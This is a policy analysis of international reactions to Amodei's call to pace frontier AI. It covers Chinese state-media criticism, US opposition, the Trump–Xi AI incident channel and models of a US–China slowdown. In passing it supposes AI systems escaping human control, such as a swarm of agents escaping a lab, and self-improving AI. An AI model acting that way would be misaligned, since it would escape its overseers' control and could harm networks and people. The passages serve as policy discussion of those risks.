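The essay's passages on China caused most of the controversy. Amodei wrote that the American lead over authoritarian regimes limits how far democracies can slow down, because projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wanted to keep that lead "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access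 to data centers outside China. He also wanted better protection against model theft and unauthorized distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

These demands follow from his own numbers. He hoped to gain 12 to 24 months for safety research, but most measures from 2026 put the American lead at three to eight months. If democracies can't slow by more than their lead, they can gain at most two thirds of the time he wanted, and perhaps only an eighth. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or a bigger lead. In an earlier policy paper, Anthropic said that stricter export controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that such a lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

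A lead that long would last about as long as the slowdown Amodei wanted. But the lead might come too late, since he thought a dangerous swarm could be possible by 2027.

### How Beijing answered

When reporters asked about the essay on 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Global Times had already published an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China.

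China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, called the statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* quotes a China Daily editorial's complaint that a "global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." The editorial also said the two countries should cooperate on dangers that neither can manage alone, and welcomed their planned talks on AI safety. On the same day, TC260 released version 3.0 of its safety framework, which warned about self-improving AI much as Amodei had.

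The state security minister, Chen Yixin, also published his essay on AI risks that weekend. In it, he accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The essay appeared only a day after Amodei's, so Chen may well have written it before Amodei's came out. It is better evidence of what the security ministry already thought than of how the ministry judged the proposal.

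The American executives coordinated less than the phrase "coordinated play" suggests. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators, while Musk replied only, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan.

Global Times followed its editorial with a longer investigation into the executives' motives. Its main evidence was that the labs' conduct didn't match their words:

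- Reuters had reported the day before the essay that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, hoping to raise $100 billion at a value of about $2 trillion.
- Anthropic had recently agreed to huge purchases of computing power, including $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years.
- OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September.
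- Tests and audits would cost established companies less, relative to their size, than newer and smaller ones.

One Chinese analyst told the newspaper that if Anthropic's growth slowed, the company could now tell investors it was being responsible. That is possible, but Anthropic executives had already called for slower development during the summer, before Reuters reported the planned sale. A chief executive also risks putting off investors by warning that the industry's products might take over the internet.

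The computing contracts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Amodei never proposed to stop training models and Anthropic also needs computers to serve its customers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before Altman endorsed the essay, so the release broke no promise he made in endorsing it. The point about compliance costs is harder to dismiss, because a company can sincerely believe in a rule that also burdens its competitors.

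Some Americans had the same doubts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous and that regulation could help. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing its share sale, and he objected to letting the industry police itself.

### The same doubts in both capitals

Much of this reasoning resembles the American case against Chinese safety statements.

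| Reason for doubt | Chinese critics on American labs | American critics on Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's share sale | TC260 released its framework ten days before a summit |
| Conduct | The labs keep buying computing power and releasing models | Chinese labs are working on AI that improves itself |
| Self-interest | The leader wants to preserve its advantage | The follower wants time to catch up |
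| Cost | Big companies can easily afford the proposed rules | The framework binds nobody |
| Reliability | No company will really slow down | Beijing won't keep strong commitments |

The timing is weak evidence of motive in either case. TC260 releases its framework every September, and Amodei could cite alarming incidents from that summer. We also can't judge developers' sincerity from their conduct, because sincere and cynical developers both warn about AI while building it.

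The arguments about self-interest are the least useful because they can't be used to tell which country is sincere. Critics can say the leading country wants a slowdown to protect its lead, or that the other country wants one to catch up.

The cases differ in two ways, though. Chinese critics knew Amodei wanted to hold China back because he said so, while American critics who suspect Beijing of using safety talk to gain ground have to infer that motive. But Amodei also backed his proposal with a commitment that others could check. By late November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who might expose embarrassing failures. Working with them is better evidence of sincerity than another warning would have been, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to slow down.

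### Skepticism outside the state media

The harsh official replies led some Americans to conclude that China had rejected any cooperation on AI safety. Sheehan and Zhuang disagree. They found that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China and barely addressed pacing. They argue that when someone combines a technology proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, the Party will respond to the attack.

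Outside state media, much of the Chinese technology press reported the debate fairly neutrally, describing the executives' positions and the different camps. Many people in technology and policy circles were skeptical. Some questioned Amodei's motives, as Karpf did, and others doubted the plan could work. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response.

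That last finding is the most encouraging for supporters of a slowdown, but it is the hardest to check. People who talk to foreign researchers about AI policy may be unusually open to cooperation, and influencing a debate doesn't necessarily mean controlling what a lab does. Sheehan and Zhuang themselves stress that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing."

Analysts interviewed by the Guardian also described a mix of resistance and common ground, according to the Greek news site Enikos. Lian Jye Su of Omdia said China would not accept a slowdown on American companies' terms, because the government considers AI essential to national sovereignty and sees such calls as an attempt to lock in the American lead. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. Both can be right, because Beijing may agree with much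 of Amodei's assessment of the problem and still reject a plan that begins with fewer chips for China.

### Washington said no as well

President Trump opposed the slowdown at least as strongly as Beijing did. On 14 September he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The columnist in The New Indian Express answered by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in his work on regulatory capture that industries generally seek regulation for their own benefit.

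The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country couldn't have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs to answer for what they create but considered it important to stay ahead of China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, reports both statements. David Sacks, by then a former White House official, called the proposal regulatory capture and told its supporters to "stop pretending" that their motive was purely altruistic. Global Times quoted him as evidence that Americans also saw the proposal as self-interested.

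Johnson argued against a moratorium, but Amodei had only proposed pacing. Sacks's charge resembled the one in Chinese state media, although he has usually opposed AI rules by arguing that they would help China.

Trump thought the slowdown proposed in Amodei's essay would let China win, while Global Times thought the essay's plan would keep China behind. Trump focused on slower American development, which would help Chinese labs catch up if nothing else changed. Global Times focused on tighter chip controls, which would make catching up harder. The net effect would depend on how much American labs slowed and how well the controls worked. Amodei didn't claim to have solved that problem, and he told CBS News that China's possible refusal to slow down was the "toughest dilemma" in his plan.

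In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears from people who discuss AI safety: America must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. He says that very intelligent people in the industry have told him they aren't experts on China and then relied on a claim about what China will do.

The third step is the weakest, because nobody had offered Beijing an agreement that it could refuse, and the American president didn't want one either. The second step isn't quite what Amodei believes, since he thinks the United States could slow down somewhat and still stay ahead.

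### The summit and the promised talks

Trump and Xi met at the White House for about three hours on 24 September. The guest list for that evening's state dinner included Altman and Musk, two of the three executives China Daily had accused of coordinating against China.

The visit's results are easy to overstate, because the firmest claims about them come from one government's document and the rest from remarks by officials.

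| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The countries have set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, 25 September |
| The next exchange will take place by November 2026 | White House fact sheet |
| They will set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents | White House fact sheet |
| They are discussing how to warn each other about incidents that threaten national security | Bessent, speaking four days before the summit |
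| China, like the United States, wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" | Trump, on social media before the talks |
| Both countries have a responsibility to keep AI under human control | Xi, speaking on 24 September |

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the terms from The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The remarks by Trump, Bessent and Xi come from WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Beijing did not immediately comment on the American statements.

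The leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The new name doesn't mean the talks are only about systems smarter than people.

Both governments committed in writing to talk and to pass on warnings, but not to slow development. An incident channel could still be valuable. If a swarm of agents escaped from a Chinese lab, for example, an early warning might give American companies time to protect their networks. But the published terms don't specify what counts as an incident or how soon a government must report one, so either side could withhold a warning without clearly violating them.

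Trump's claim that China wanted to leave AI alone deserves the most caution, because it suited his own argument against regulation and is hard to reconcile with the rules Beijing has been adding every year. He may have meant only that neither country wanted a joint limit on development.

The leaders planned to meet again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November and at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Korea Times read the deadline for the next AI exchange as referring to the Shenzhen summit. A brief conversation between the two presidents could satisfy that deadline, even if no technical expert explained how a lab tests its models.

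During the autumn, Trump went from denying AI's danger to accepting that someone should manage it, though he still opposed strong rules. He announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Not falling far behind China was still his main condition for accepting weaker rules.

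The White House also published an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In November, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, much as he had asked, though his essay may not have influenced the decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, still only outlined possible legislation to limit the speed of AI development. The part of his plan aimed at China therefore became binding American policy before the part aimed at American labs.

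### Asking a rival to slow down while holding it back

Amodei had a reason to combine the two demands. If the United States loosened chip controls to win Beijing's trust, its lead would probably shrink, and American labs would have less time to slow down. Leaving the controls out of the essay wouldn't have hidden them from anyone, because they had been American policy since 2022.

But combining a slowdown with chip controls made the proposal easy to dismiss. A Chinese official would read that America might slow down but also intended to keep China as far behind as possible. A government that only wanted to stay ahead could have endorsed both ideas. The chip controls hurt China far more than they hurt the labs proposing the slowdown, so they were not a costly signal and did not show that those labs would accept a sacrifice themselves.

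The New Indian Express columnist describes a model of this problem by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Two players consider how far apart they are, how much the winner would gain, how bad a loss of control would be, and whether the prize exists. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. The columnist says Amodei assumes this outcome in his essay and wants to prevent it with export controls. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

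That is a good argument for telling Beijing more about dangerous incidents. The columnist says Amodei gave that subject one sentence and chips three paragraphs. But the argument doesn't make chip controls useless, because a follower short of chips may advance more slowly even if it is just as eager.

A joint limit would also need a way to catch cheating. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improvement is SALT, the Cold War arms talks that capped missiles, but satellites can't measure self-improvement as they could count missiles. The columnist prefers a comparison with the 1963 test ban treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. By that reasoning, the first agreements on AI should cover things that both governments can observe. Evaluators inside labs might eventually let governments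 observe more, but each government would have to admit people the other trusted.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a different order. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would resume development only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, and he would then proceed as slowly as possible and try to slow China down.

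As a signal, a pause would require a much greater sacrifice than an essay, and it would be riskier. Chinese labs might catch up in less than a year, and Beijing could prolong negotiations until they did. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and supports export controls alongside talks with China.

The events of September can't show which of them is right. Beijing didn't denounce the summer's calls for a slowdown, which fits Sheehan and Zhuang's view that it was reacting in September to the attack on China. But Amodei's essay was also more detailed than those calls and came out less than two weeks before a summit, when reporters had good reason to ask the Foreign Ministry about it. The ministry might have been almost as dismissive if he hadn't mentioned chips.

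Amodei also spoke for only one company, and the US president rejected the idea within days. Beijing never had to decide whether to accept an American slowdown, because the American government never offered one. A better test would be for Washington to propose verifiable limits that bind both countries, without attaching new chip controls. If Chinese officials dismissed that too, their complaints about containment would look much more like an excuse.
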